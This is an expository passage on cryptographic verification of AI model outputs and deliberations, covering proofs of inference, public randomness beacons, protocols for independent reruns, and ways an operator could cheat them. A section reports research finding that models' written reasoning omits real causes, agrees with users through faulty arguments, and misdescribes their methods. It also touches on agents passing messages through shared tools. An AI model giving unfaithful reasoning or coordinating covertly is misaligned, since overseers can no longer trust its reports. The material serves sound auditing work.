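Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a checker confirm a product with far less work than computing it. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C:

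```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

1. The operator commits to A and B and states C.
2. The checker draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, say r = 3 and s = 2. It blends the rows of C with the weights 1 − r = −2 and r = 3, which gives (91, 106). It then blends those two numbers with the weights 1 − s = −1 and s = 2, which gives 121.
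3. The same blending turns A into the row (7, 8) and B into the column (7, 9). If C is correct, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121.
4. The operator draws a straight line through each pair, 7 + X for A and 7 + 2X for B, and sends their product, g(X) = 49 + 21X + 2X². The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
5. The checker draws another random number, say t = 5, and computes g(5) = 204. It asks the operator for the values of the two lines at 5, which are 12 and 17, and confirms that 12 × 17 = 204.

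At the end, the checker needs one number derived from A and one derived from B. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so doubling that number adds only one round. Thirteen rounds are enough for a product that adds up 5,120 terms per entry, the width of Qwen2.5-32B (the open model in Solberg's main tests).

If A holds weights, the operator has to show that 12 is the right blend of the numbers committed to in C_W. Solberg's commitment lets the operator do this by treating the weights as coefficients of polynomials and recording each polynomial's values at twice as many points as it has coefficients. Two different polynomials agree at fewer than half of those points, so checks at random points expose a false one. If B holds activations, its blended number becomes a claim about the step that produced them. The checker traces these claims back through the layers to the prompt's tokens,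 which it already knows.

### Tables for everything else

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a model also has to round numbers and compute exponentials. For these, the operator shows that each value it used appears in a fixed public table.

Suppose the rules allow only numbers from 0 to 7, and the operator used 3, 5 and 3. It commits to a list of counts, two for 3 and one for 5. The checker then draws a random Z and tests whether

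Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v)

where the aᵢ are the values used and m(v) is the count for table entry v. At Z = 10, the left side is 1/7 + 1/5 + 1/7 and the right side is 2/7 + 1/5, and both equal 17/35. If the operator had used 9 instead of 5, the left side would be 9/7. No counts that it fixed in advance could match, except at a few unlucky values of Z. Ulrich Haböck described this method, called LogUp, in 2022. To tie an input to its output, as in the row (1, 377) of the toy table, the checker merges the two into one number with a random multiplier.

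The same test works for rounding. The integer model divides 1,001 by 16 and rounds to 63. The operator shows that 1,001 + 8 − 16 × 63, which is 1, lies between 0 and 15. If the operator claimed 64, the result would be −15, which isn't in the table.

Proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime p, so that numbers stay small enough for fast hardware. In Solberg's system, p is 2,130,706,433. The product 130,050 × 16,384 exceeds p by 32,767, so it has the same remainder as 32,767, and without extra checks a cheating operator could substitute one for the other. The table test has a similar gap, because p copies of a forbidden value add up to a multiple of p, which leaves a remainder of zero, and the test misses them. A proof for 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B needs 108 billion lookups, about 50 times p, so Solberg splits them into 103 batches and tests each one.

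### Soundness error and Fiat–Shamir

Suppose the operator changes 50 to 51 in C. The blended value becomes 127, so the operator can't send the true g and must instead send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so at most two of the 101 possible values of t would hide the change. The change also goes undetected if r or s is 0, as in 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs. The false product therefore passes at most about 4% of the time, a probability called the soundness error.

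Real systems reduce the soundness error by drawing random numbers from a much larger set, which has about 2¹²⁴ members for the sumchecks in Solberg's system. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, which includes the effect of a small computational puzzle that the prover must solve for each attempt.

The checker must draw its random numbers after the operator has committed. An operator who knew in advance that r = 3 and s = 2 could change 22 to 25 and 50 to 52, and the blend would still be 121. But a published record has no checker present to draw numbers. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing each random number as a hash of everything the operator has sent so far. If the operator changes an entry of C, then r and s change too. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check later without contacting the operator.

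An operator can now retry in private until the hash produces numbers that let a false proof pass, so the soundness error must be small enough to make success unlikely even after many attempts. With an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, the chance of success after 2⁶⁴ attempts would be about one in 550 billion. This calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random, a standard but unproven assumption.

### Keeping the weights secret

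A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The toy proof isn't, because the polynomial g reveals information about A and B. The operator can fix this by committing to a random polynomial beforehand and running the protocol on a mixture of that polynomial and g, so that the checker sees only masked numbers.

Solberg's proofs lack this protection. Each one opens 153 random places in every block of encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs of one model would let a reader reconstruct all its weights. This is harmless if the weights are public, but it would expose a secret model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, though a company using it has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA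 escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Researchers could prove inference for small image-recognition networks several years before they could do so for language models. The 2024 system zkLLM combined sumcheck with table lookups and a special protocol for attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other. According to Solberg, zkLLM's largest reported run covered 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model and took 803 seconds.

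In 2025 the company Lagrange introduced DeepProve, first for GPT-2, a small 2019 model, and then for Google's Gemma 3. Lagrange calls DeepProve the first system to prove a full language-model inference. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) credits zkLLM with proving full inferences a year earlier, although the paper's own system is built on DeepProve's code.

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and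 checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's rate, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but hasn't released its code.

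The team also proved in Lean that the protocol accepts only true claims, apart from the soundness error. The theorem covers a slow reference verifier. The fast C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same thing. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended claims, much as Buzzard had to compare the version of Fermat's theorem proved in Lean with a reference.

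Solberg's Sable appeared the same month. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a newer chip than the H100. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as running the original model in faster standard software. The second ratio is close to FlashProve's. Per weight and token, Sable was 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though its chip has 3.5 times as many cores as the one in the zkLLM tests.

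The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, written before either system appeared, described real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Neither system produces such proofs yet. FlashProve's repository labels the code an unmaintained research artifact, and according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in Claude.

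### How much of the reply a proof covers

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second is measured in tokens the model reads. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token per 1,024-token request. If an operator proved the Fermat record this way, more than 99.9% of the text would go unchecked. An optional setting covers every token of a reply and adds no measurable overhead. But it accepts tokens other than the model's top choice, within limits the verifier sets, and Ticong notes that passing this check doesn't establish how the text was generated.

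| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Reply tokens checked | One by default, or all under a looser rule | All |
| Choice of token | Top-scoring token only | Top-scoring, or sampled from a seed that the operator didn't choose |
| End of the reply | Not checked | Checked |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Secret weights | Stay secret | Leak after many proofs |

The comparison of the two comes mostly from Solberg, whose system competes with Anthropic's. Sable covers more of the points that matter most for a deliberation. Under FlashProve, an operator could cut a reply short just before the model raised an objection, and the shortened text would pass as a complete reply. Solberg's statement includes a stopping rule, under which a reply ends only when the model writes an end token or reaches a length limit fixed in advance. Sampling also matters, because an operator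 who reruns a deliberation at temperature zero gets the same text every time.

Both systems take the input as given. If the prompt contains a search result, the proof shows how the model continued from it, but not that the search took place, so the runtime still has to log tool results. The reader also needs the entire input to check the proof. Solberg points out that if an operator adds a hidden system prompt, the check will fail because the proof covers a different text from the one the reader has. The operator would therefore have to publish the system prompt.

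Readers also need a reliable source for C_W. Anyone can recompute it for an open model, but only the developer can for a secret one. If the operator is the only source, a proof shows that the same weights produced every entry, but not that they are the weights the operator sells under a given name. An outside evaluator who has tested the model could publish C_W alongside the results.

### The integer gap

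The proof covers the integer model, but people ordinarily use the floating-point original, and the two often disagree. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies, generated in the ordinary way, with the integer version of Llama 4 Maverick. Every reply contained at least one token that the integer model would not have ranked first.

This is expected given the error rates. On encyclopedia text, FlashProve's integer model chose a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one test set and 9.4% in another. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original at only 86.3% of positions. Disagreement should be less common on text the model wrote itself, where its choices are usually clearer, but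 a single mismatch is enough to make a long reply differ from the original.

An operator therefore can't generate a deliberation with ordinary software and add exact proofs afterwards. It has to run the integer model from the start, and that model is slightly worse. Solberg's version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the original scored 83.2% and 88.6%. Two common ways of compressing the model to eight bits lost much less accuracy. Solberg traced about a third of the gap to the low precision of some of the numbers used in attention, and estimated that raising that precision would multiply the proving time by 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and almost 1.7 for 16,384.

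The original and integer models can also disagree on close calls. The toy table gives "yes" a probability of 0.7309 instead of 0.7311, so with a draw of 0.7310 the original outputs "yes" and the integer model outputs "no". Neither answer is more authentic, but an operator with access to both models could publish whichever verdict it prefers. A plan registered in advance should therefore specify that the integer model's verdict counts.

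Solberg's function is also undefined on inputs that make some intermediate value too large, and the prover then stops without producing a proof. An operator could use this as an excuse for a missing entry. If the model is open, a reader can check the excuse by rerunning the function on that input.

When a model is secret, failed proofs may leak information about it. Song argues that if a provider serves text generated with floating-point arithmetic but can prove only text generated with integer arithmetic, each failed proof reveals something about the hidden activations to outsiders, and the leak would become substantial over enough requests.

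### Proving a random part

One way to reduce proving time is to prove only part of the computation. In Lim and Yong's approach, the operator divides the computation into chunks, about two per layer, and commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. After the operator commits, a random draw determines which chunks it has to prove. The operator always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the result to the prompt and the answer. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

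They also ran the method once on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, using a computer with two terabytes of memory. The operator proved five of 163 chunks in 21 minutes. Three of the five were chosen at random from a pool of 161. If exactly one chunk in that pool is false, the chance of finding it is 3 in 161, or just under 2%. It would take 160 separate audits of the same falsehood to raise that chance to 95%.

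If a hash of the operator's own commitments picks the sample, the operator can keep retrying until it gets a favorable one, as with replay. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. They recommend that an independent service accept exactly one commitment per request before anyone draws the sample. Their prototype doesn't hide the weights, and it relies on test parameters whose creator might be able to forge proofs. Its integer model matched the original at about 85% of positions. An earlier version kept too few digits and produced nonsense.

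Song's FlashProve-Next aims to close the integer gap by letting the operator serve ordinary floating-point text while the proof checks that each sampled step lies within the rounding error expected for that step. The errors don't accumulate, because every check starts from the values the model actually used. Song reports no false rejections in nearly four million checks on the newest type of chip tested. The design would also cover hidden system prompts and reasoning without revealing them. A provider that returns only a summary of its model's reasoning could prove that the answer followed from the reasoning it withheld.

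The default settings, however, allow a provider to skip just under half the computation or replace just under half the tokens in every reply. Song chose these limits to catch companies that save money by running cheaper models, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text by someone willing to pay for the full computation. An operator who tampers with the record of a deliberation falls under this exclusion. In an entry of 1,000 tokens, the operator could replace 490, and changing "succeeds" to "fails" may take only one. Tightening the limit to 10% multiplies the computation needed for proving by 6.6 and still allows almost 100 changed tokens.

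The design has another gap, which Song describes as exotic. A provider could blank out most of the model's processing of the earlier text while keeping every sampled step consistent. Song estimates this would save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, but hasn't measured how much it would harm the answers. In a long deliberation, the model would hardly take the preceding arguments into account.

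The results are also very early. Song is a lone independent researcher reporting his own measurements, and his main full demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

An operator can instead fully prove a random sample of sequences. The odds of catching tampering are the same as when a checker replays random entries, so 300 proofs are a good test for widespread tampering but would almost certainly miss a single decisive change.

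### The price of six billion tokens

Solberg puts the cost of one 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, with the GPU rented at $2.50 an hour. If the Fermat text came from a model with 32 billion weights and divided evenly into sequences of that length, it would need about 1.46 million proofs.

| | One proof | The whole record | 300 random proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6.4 cents | About $94,000 | $19 |
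| Size | 134.8 MiB | About 188 TiB | 39 GiB |
| Checking time on one core | 19 seconds | About 320 days | 94 minutes |

The operator would need about 143 GPUs to finish the proofs within the 11 days of the Fermat run. The proofs would take up more than 8,000 times as much space as the text. They would also reveal the weights after 19,000 proofs, about 1.3% of the total.

Combining four sequences in one proof would cut the cost to about $64,000 and the size to about 84 TiB. Recursion could reduce the size even more. The operator would prove that a checker accepted the original proofs and publish only the much shorter result. Solberg has built the part that covers the checker's hashing, which would add about 6% to the proving time, but the rest doesn't exist yet.

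These figures make the technique look more practical than it is, because they leave out prompts and tool results, as if every sequence started empty. Agents that work for days reread long inputs, and the model's attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Doubling the text therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, and each comparison needs at least one table lookup. At 100,000 tokens, Sable would need roughly six times as many lookups per token as at 4,096. In practice the proof wouldn't finish, because a sequence of 32,000 tokens already exceeded the memory of Solberg's GPU.

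Proving time also grows with the number of weights the model uses for each token. At Sable's rate, proving the same text would cost about $940,000 for a model that used ten times as many. Models that activate only a small part of their weights are cheaper to prove. At FlashProve's speed, proving six billion tokens would cost about $30,000 with an H100 at $2 an hour. But FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, and many messages between agents are longer.

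An operator can already afford full proofs of a deliberation's final stage if it can fit that stage into short sequences. It could prove the last 100 sequences, in which the model weighs the arguments and gives its verdict, for less than $10, and check the rest by sampling and replay. It should commit to that division in advance, because otherwise it could move any falsehood to the part that is checked less closely.

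### Reasoning text and reasons

Even a perfect proof shows only that the model produced the text. Readers of a deliberation usually want to know why the system reached its conclusion, and the text may not explain that accurately. In an article on Anthropic's attempts to trace the computation inside Claude, Fortune (2025) reported that nobody knew whether a model's written chain of thought accurately represents the steps it takes, and that there was often evidence that it doesn't.

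According to Inc. Russia's summary of the same research, Claude does arithmetic by computing an approximate answer and an exact one in parallel, but describes a different method when asked. It can also build a plausible but logically faulty argument to agree with the user. An operator could put a hint of the desired conclusion in the prompt and get a polished argument for it, with a valid cryptographic proof for every token.

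Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this more directly in 2025. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. The models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the rates may not apply to current systems or to moral questions. But if a deliberation left out its real reasons this often, its record could be fully genuine and still mislead a reader about what led to the verdict.

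A reader can partly test whether the written arguments decided the verdict by removing one from the record and running the model again from that point. If the verdict stays the same whichever argument is removed, the arguments probably didn't decide it. A cryptographic proof would show that the same weights produced the new verdict. A single rerun could differ by chance, so the test needs many reruns, and the operator would have to show that it hadn't reported only the ones it liked.

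## Showing that reruns ran separately

An operator can easily make one run look like many by copying a text and changing a few words, or by letting each run read the previous one's conclusion before it starts. Readers can't tell from the word "independent" whether the operator ruled this out, because people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Suppose an operator reports that a model judged a white lie acceptable in 20 independent runs. This could mean any of the following:

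- The model generated an answer 20 times, and nobody copied one answer 20 times.
- The runs were separate, so no output of one could have affected another.
- Someone other than the operator carried out some of the runs.
- The runs had uncorrelated errors, so a mistake in one made a mistake in another no more likely.

Cryptography can provide evidence for everything on this list except uncorrelated errors. Twenty runs of one model share the same weights, so they tend to share its blind spots. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, averaging n runs is worth as much as averaging

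n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

runs with uncorrelated errors. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9 runs.

Rerunning a model at temperature zero shows even less, because the text should be the same each time. A match is evidence that the computer executed the model correctly, but 20 identical texts count as only one verdict. Solberg notes that an operator could answer a repeated request at temperature zero with a stored proof, and that this would be harmless. To measure how often a model reaches a verdict, the operator has to sample with a different seed for each run, and readers need evidence that the operator didn't choose the seeds.

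### Seeds from a public beacon

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs a randomness beacon called drand. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* lists 18 member organizations, including Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation and University College London. *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023), written by a drand developer, introduced a network that issues a new value every three seconds.

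The nodes produce each value by jointly signing the round's number with a secret key that none of them knows. They create the key together, and each holds one share of it. In a toy version, any two of three nodes can sign, and the secret key is 7. The shares lie on the line 7 + 4x, so nodes 1, 2 and 3 hold 11, 15 and 19. If the hash of the round number is 5, each node multiplies its share by 5 and publishes the result.

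| Nodes that respond | What they publish | Line extended back to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 55 and 75 | 35 |
| 1 and 3 | 55 and 95 | 35 |
| 2 and 3 | 75 and 95 | 35 |

Every pair gets 35, which is 7 × 5, the signature that the whole key would have produced. The round's random value is the hash of that signature. In the toy version, anyone can divide 35 by 5 to find the key. The real nodes multiply points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse that. Anyone can check the signature against the network's public key.

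The signature depends only on the key and the round number, which is why drand's *Cryptography* describes the value as unbiasable. A node can refuse to take part, but the others will still reach the same value. In a simpler beacon, where each member submits a random number and the members add them up, the last member to submit could see the total first and withhold its number if it disliked the result.

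The nodes can still cheat by working out values early. drand's *Concepts*, the network's specification, requires more than half of the nodes to sign, and in October 2023 the threshold was 12 of 22. Any 12 colluding nodes can compute every future value, though they can't change any, while a smaller group learns nothing useful about future values. The League regularly gives its nodes new shares, but the underlying key stays the same, so this makes stolen old shares useless only if nobody has held 12 of them at the same time. EPFL, which worked with Anthropic on FlashProve, is a listed member, but one member can't predict a round.

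Anyone can calculate which round falls at a given moment:

round = ⌊(t − 1,692,803,367) / 3⌋ + 1

Here t is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the large number is the moment the three-second network started, in August 2023. Noon UTC on 1 March 2027 is round 37,033,012. An operator should specify the round by its number rather than the time, because after an outage the nodes produce the missed rounds late but with the same values. The operator also needs a fallback in case the beacon closes. *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a page on the grant-tracking site Karma, lists upkeep work through the last quarter of 2026. A plan for later years shouldn't assume that the funding will continue.

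### A protocol for twenty reruns

With a beacon, an operator can run a model 20 times in a way that outsiders can check:

1. The operator logs a plan, and witnesses countersign the log's root. The plan contains the weight commitment C_W, the full prompt x, the Merkle root of any sources the model may consult, the sampling settings, the number of runs, a rule for reading each verdict, a deadline, and the number of a beacon round at least a day away.
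2. Everyone waits for that round, and the beacon issues the value b.
3. The operator computes a seed for each run i from 1 to 20: rᵢ = H(b ‖ i).
4. The operator generates the 20 outputs and, before the deadline, logs a salted commitment to each: cᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ i ‖ yᵢ).
5. After the deadline, the operator reveals all the outputs and salts.
6. The operator attaches a proof of inference to each output, or outsiders replay all 20.
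7. Readers count the verdicts out of 20. A run that is missing, late or unproven counts against the operator's conclusion.

In Solberg's proof system, the operator can enter H(b ‖ i) in place of the client's random number. A proof for a sequence of 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, took Solberg's GPU 398 seconds. Twenty proofs would take 2.2 hours and cost about $5.50 at his assumed rate of $2.50 an hour.

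Solberg warns that a server could refuse requests until a client's random number yields a favorable seed. Under this protocol, a refusal shows up as a missing run. A crash doesn't justify a missing run, because the operator can restart the run with the same seed and, with exact integer software, get the same text.

Such software also makes the commitments in step 4 almost redundant, because each output has only one possible value once the beacon has issued b. The commitments matter more when readers rely on an approximate replay or when several parties share the runs.

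Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers "yes" to a prompt. If 17 of them answer "yes", the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 62% to 97%. The rate is not the probability that "yes" is correct.

### Why the other runs can't have shaped an answer

Suppose a proof shows that

y₇ = F(W, x, r₇)

The procedure F takes only the weights, the prompt and the seed as inputs. The operator fixed the weights and the prompt in public before the beacon issued b, and b determined the seed. Run 3 had no influence on y₇, because run 7 would have had the same three inputs whatever text run 3 produced.

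This argument doesn't depend on which machine did the work. One computer could have produced all 20 outputs in a row, with run 3's text still in memory when run 7 began. The operator could also have used run 3's text as guesses to speed up run 7. This technique, called speculative decoding, saves time because a model can check several guessed tokens at once, and it doesn't have to change the text if the model keeps only guesses that match what it would have written. Song makes a similar distinction about his own proof system, which shows that a provider holds a valid trace of the computation but not which GPU ran it.

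The argument relies on six assumptions, and a determined operator could try to break each one.

| Assumption | How an operator could break it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Each output equals F(W, x, rᵢ) exactly | Choose between nearly tied tokens after reading the other runs | Exact proofs, or replay with repeatable software |
| Nobody knew b when the operator logged the plan | Collude with 12 beacon nodes, or backdate the plan | Witness countersignatures from well before the round |
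| The weights contain no run's conclusion | Train the model on the output of an earlier run | A weight commitment older than the question |
| The prompt contains no run's conclusion | Include a summary of an earlier run | Publishing the whole prompt |
| The runs receive nothing except the prompt | Let them use tools, memory or the web | Frozen sources |
| Readers learn about all the runs | Publish only the favourable ones | Counting against the plan |

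The first assumption fails with any replay that tolerates rounding differences, because the operator can then choose between nearly tied tokens. After reading the other 19 runs, it can use those choices to steer the twentieth toward the majority. Even an honest operator can break the assumption by accident if ordinary software batches several runs together, because one run can then affect the rounding in another.

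The assumption about b still holds if b leaks slightly early. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who knocks half the nodes offline could become the only party able to complete a value, see it first and delay its release. Seeing a value a few seconds or minutes early doesn't help an operator whose plan has been in a witnessed log for a day. An operator that controls 12 nodes is more dangerous, because it can compute b before it writes the plan, run many prompts privately with the resulting seeds, and register the prompt that gives the best 20 answers.

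Training is harder to detect. An operator could fine-tune a model until it defends a certain moral view 95% of the time, then commit to the weights and follow every step of the protocol, and all the proofs would be valid. The safest choice is a model that its developer released before anyone planned the deliberation, with a weight commitment that an outside evaluator published when it was released.

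### Tools, memory and the web

Agents that search the web or share files can influence one another through what they read. Run 3 might post its conclusion on a public wiki, where run 7 later finds it. The influence can be unintentional, for example if a search engine ranks a page higher after several runs have opened it. Shared software can also carry messages, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

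A stronger proof of the transcript doesn't show that the reruns ran separately. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove an agent's whole transcript at once and tie each tool result to evidence that the tool returned it. For a web page, the evidence is a proof about the encrypted connection to the site. For a program, it is a proof that the program ran correctly. They report proving one coding-assistant session in about 100 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds. The method would stop an operator from inventing a search result, but the wiki page that run 3 edited is a genuine page, so run 7's transcript would still pass.

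The remedy is to freeze the sources. Before the beacon round, the operator saves a collection of documents D and puts its Merkle root in the plan. A fixed search program then looks only in D, so each output becomes

yᵢ = F(W, x, D, rᵢ)

and the argument works as before, because D is public and no run can change it. Calculators and other programs can also be part of F if they always return the same result and have no network connection. The operator shouldn't assemble the collection itself, since it could include an essay based on an earlier run. It could instead use an outside archive of the web from before the model's release. The cost is that the runs can't look up anything newer, which matters less for a question about how people ought to live than for one about today's prices.

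Some assistants save notes between sessions, so a later run might read a note from run 3 such as "concluded that lying is acceptable". Each run should start with an empty memory, or with one whose exact contents are in the plan.

When dozens of agents deliberate in parallel, the result depends on whose message arrives first, and the operator's software decides that. Ten such decisions with two options each lead to up to 1,024 different transcripts, and an operator who has read the other runs can choose among them. The plan therefore has to include a fixed order, such as each agent speaking in turn, which slows the work because agents must wait for one another. The Fermat agents worked in parallel and posted to a shared platform, so an exact rerun of that project would need a complete log of the order in which they read each other's messages. The operator would have controlled that order.

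### Rehearsing the prompt in private

The beacon prevents an operator from choosing the seeds, but the operator can still choose the wording of the question. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time with most wordings of a prompt, but 95% of the time with one wording in 50. The operator privately tries 50 wordings, with 20 runs each, and registers the one that gets the most "yes" answers. The 20 public runs use fresh seeds, but with the 95% wording there is still a 98% chance that at least 17 of them return "yes", compared with 0.13% for a typical wording.

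If each run takes 100,000 tokens, the 1,000 private runs take 100 million, which costs about $55 at the price used earlier for the Fermat text. The operator can try out other choices in the same way, including the temperature, the length limit, the collection of sources and the rule for reading verdicts. All of this can happen on a rented computer before the operator logs anything, so no later check of the record will reveal it.

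Publishing the prompt helps readers notice a leading question, and anyone with access to the model can try other wordings. But a harmless-looking choice, such as the order in which the prompt lists two options, might still shift the answer.

Another remedy is to let someone else write the prompts. Critics of the expected conclusion have a motive to find wordings that undermine it, so a verdict that holds up under their prompts is better evidence than any number of the operator's own runs. But critics can also rehearse, and may submit the one wording in 50 that produces a "no". Reporting the results separately for each prompt author lets readers compare them. If the operator's prompts give 90% "yes" and the critics' prompts give 20%, the verdict depends heavily on the wording.

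A beacon can also select the prompts. Each side could submit 100 wordings, and the value b would select 20 of the 200, one for each run. Neither side would know in advance which wordings will be used, and a few extreme ones would have little effect. Alternatively, a second model could rewrite a plain question in 20 ways, using seeds from the beacon, and the operator could prove that step as well. Somebody still has to write the plain question and the rewriting instructions, so this limits the operator's choices but doesn't eliminate them.

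Critics may want to keep their prompts secret until the operator has fixed the weights and settings, while the operator may worry that critics will withdraw any prompt that doesn't suit them. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) addresses both problems with encryption that opens at a chosen drand round. The signature that the nodes publish for that round is also the decryption key, so the nodes do the same work whether or not anyone is relying on them. Critics could log their encrypted prompts in advance, and everyone could read them at the same moment. However, 12 colluding nodes could read them early, and if the network shut down before the chosen round, nobody could read them at all.

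### Commit-then-reveal without proofs

Many deliberations will have no exact proofs, because the model is too large, the text is too long or the software can give different results from run to run. Readers then have to rely on weaker evidence, starting with the order in which people publish their answers.

Suppose five universities each run the same model on the same prompt. If they publish as they finish, the last one can read the other four answers and adjust its own. Commit-then-reveal prevents this. Each university logs

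c = H(salt ‖ name ‖ y)

before a deadline, and all of them reveal their salts and answers afterward. Nobody can read an answer before committing to its own. The name belongs in the hash because a lazy participant could otherwise log a copy of someone else's commitment, wait for the reveal, and present the same salt and answer as its own. With the name included, the copied commitment fails the check.

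A participant who dislikes how its answer compares with the others can still refuse to reveal it. Participants can prevent this by encrypting their answers to a beacon round that falls after the deadline, so the answers open automatically. An encrypted file might contain nonsense, but that would count as a failed run.

Commit-then-reveal can't stop two universities from sharing answers by phone before the deadline. It does nothing to keep 20 runs by a single operator separate, because the operator sees every output before committing to any.

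A tight deadline adds a little evidence that reruns ran separately. At 50 tokens a second, a 16,000-token run takes just over five minutes. If the deadline is eight minutes after the beacon round, no full run can start after another finishes and still meet it. But runs could exchange notes while in progress, and an operator with a faster model could rewrite one finished answer 19 times within a few minutes.

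### Proof of independent execution

Blockchain developers have worked on a related problem. A blockchain can't do large computations cheaply, so a system called TrueBit proposed having outsiders do them, and letting anyone challenge a wrong result. The system needs somebody to redo the work, but a paid checker could save effort by copying the answer. In *Proof of independent execution* (Drake, 2018), a post on an Ethereum research forum, Justin Drake suggested making each checker mix a personal secret into a record of its computation. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, turned the idea into a protocol:

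1. The system randomly picks at least two solvers, each of which has put down a deposit.
2. Each solver, with the address a, chooses a secret random string p. As it works, it hashes every intermediate state sⱼ together with its secret, to get Lⱼ = H(sⱼ, H(a, p)), and builds a Merkle tree from these values.
3. It submits a commitment to its answer, H(a, p, y), the tree's root, and an inclusion proof for one leaf that the root itself selects.
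4. For a set period, anyone who can reveal H(a, p) takes half of the solver's deposit.
5. The solvers then reveal p and y. If their answers differ, a referee finds the faulty step, much as in refereed delegation, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

A solver that wants to copy has two options. It can obtain all the intermediate states from someone else, which Koch and Reitwießner assume would take too many resources compared with computing them. Or it can give its secret to the person doing the work, who can then claim half the deposit anonymously. Koch and Reitwießner conjecture, but do not prove, that the scheme protects against copying.

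The scheme fails when one party controls several solvers. A participant in the forum thread asked why someone couldn't do the computation once and combine it with many secrets, and Drake conceded that this was possible. With a language model, this would take almost no extra computation. If the intermediate state is a set of 5,120 activations at two bytes each, hashing it with 20 different secrets takes about 0.1 milliseconds per token on one processor core. The operator wouldn't fear losing a deposit either, because that would happen only if it betrayed itself.

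The scheme also solves a different problem, since TrueBit's solvers all compute the same answer. Each run in the rerun protocol has its own seed, so a copy of run 3 submitted as run 7 would fail the check. Proof of independent execution would be more useful for the people who check the runs. If three universities earn a fee for replaying the same 20 outputs, two of them might report "all match" without doing any work. Asking each for a tree of activations mixed with its own secret would make such false reports riskier.

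Koch and Reitwießner's random selection also helps here. Suppose 30 institutions offer to check runs and five of them would cover for the operator. If a beacon picks three, the chance that all three would cover for the operator is 10 in 4,060, or 0.25%. If it picks two, the chance is 2.3%. Koch and Reitwießner also consider an attacker who influences which solvers are available, for example by giving the honest ones other work. The operator could do the same by hiring its critics as consultants, so the list of institutions should be final before the beacon picks.

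They mention a more thorough approach, in which a checker computes on encrypted data without the key, submits its result, and learns the answer only when somebody publishes the key. If each checker's data were encrypted under a different key, one checker would have little to copy from another. But they add that computing on fully encrypted data isn't yet practical, and that a checker that gets the key early could defeat the scheme.

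### Extra copies and separate machines

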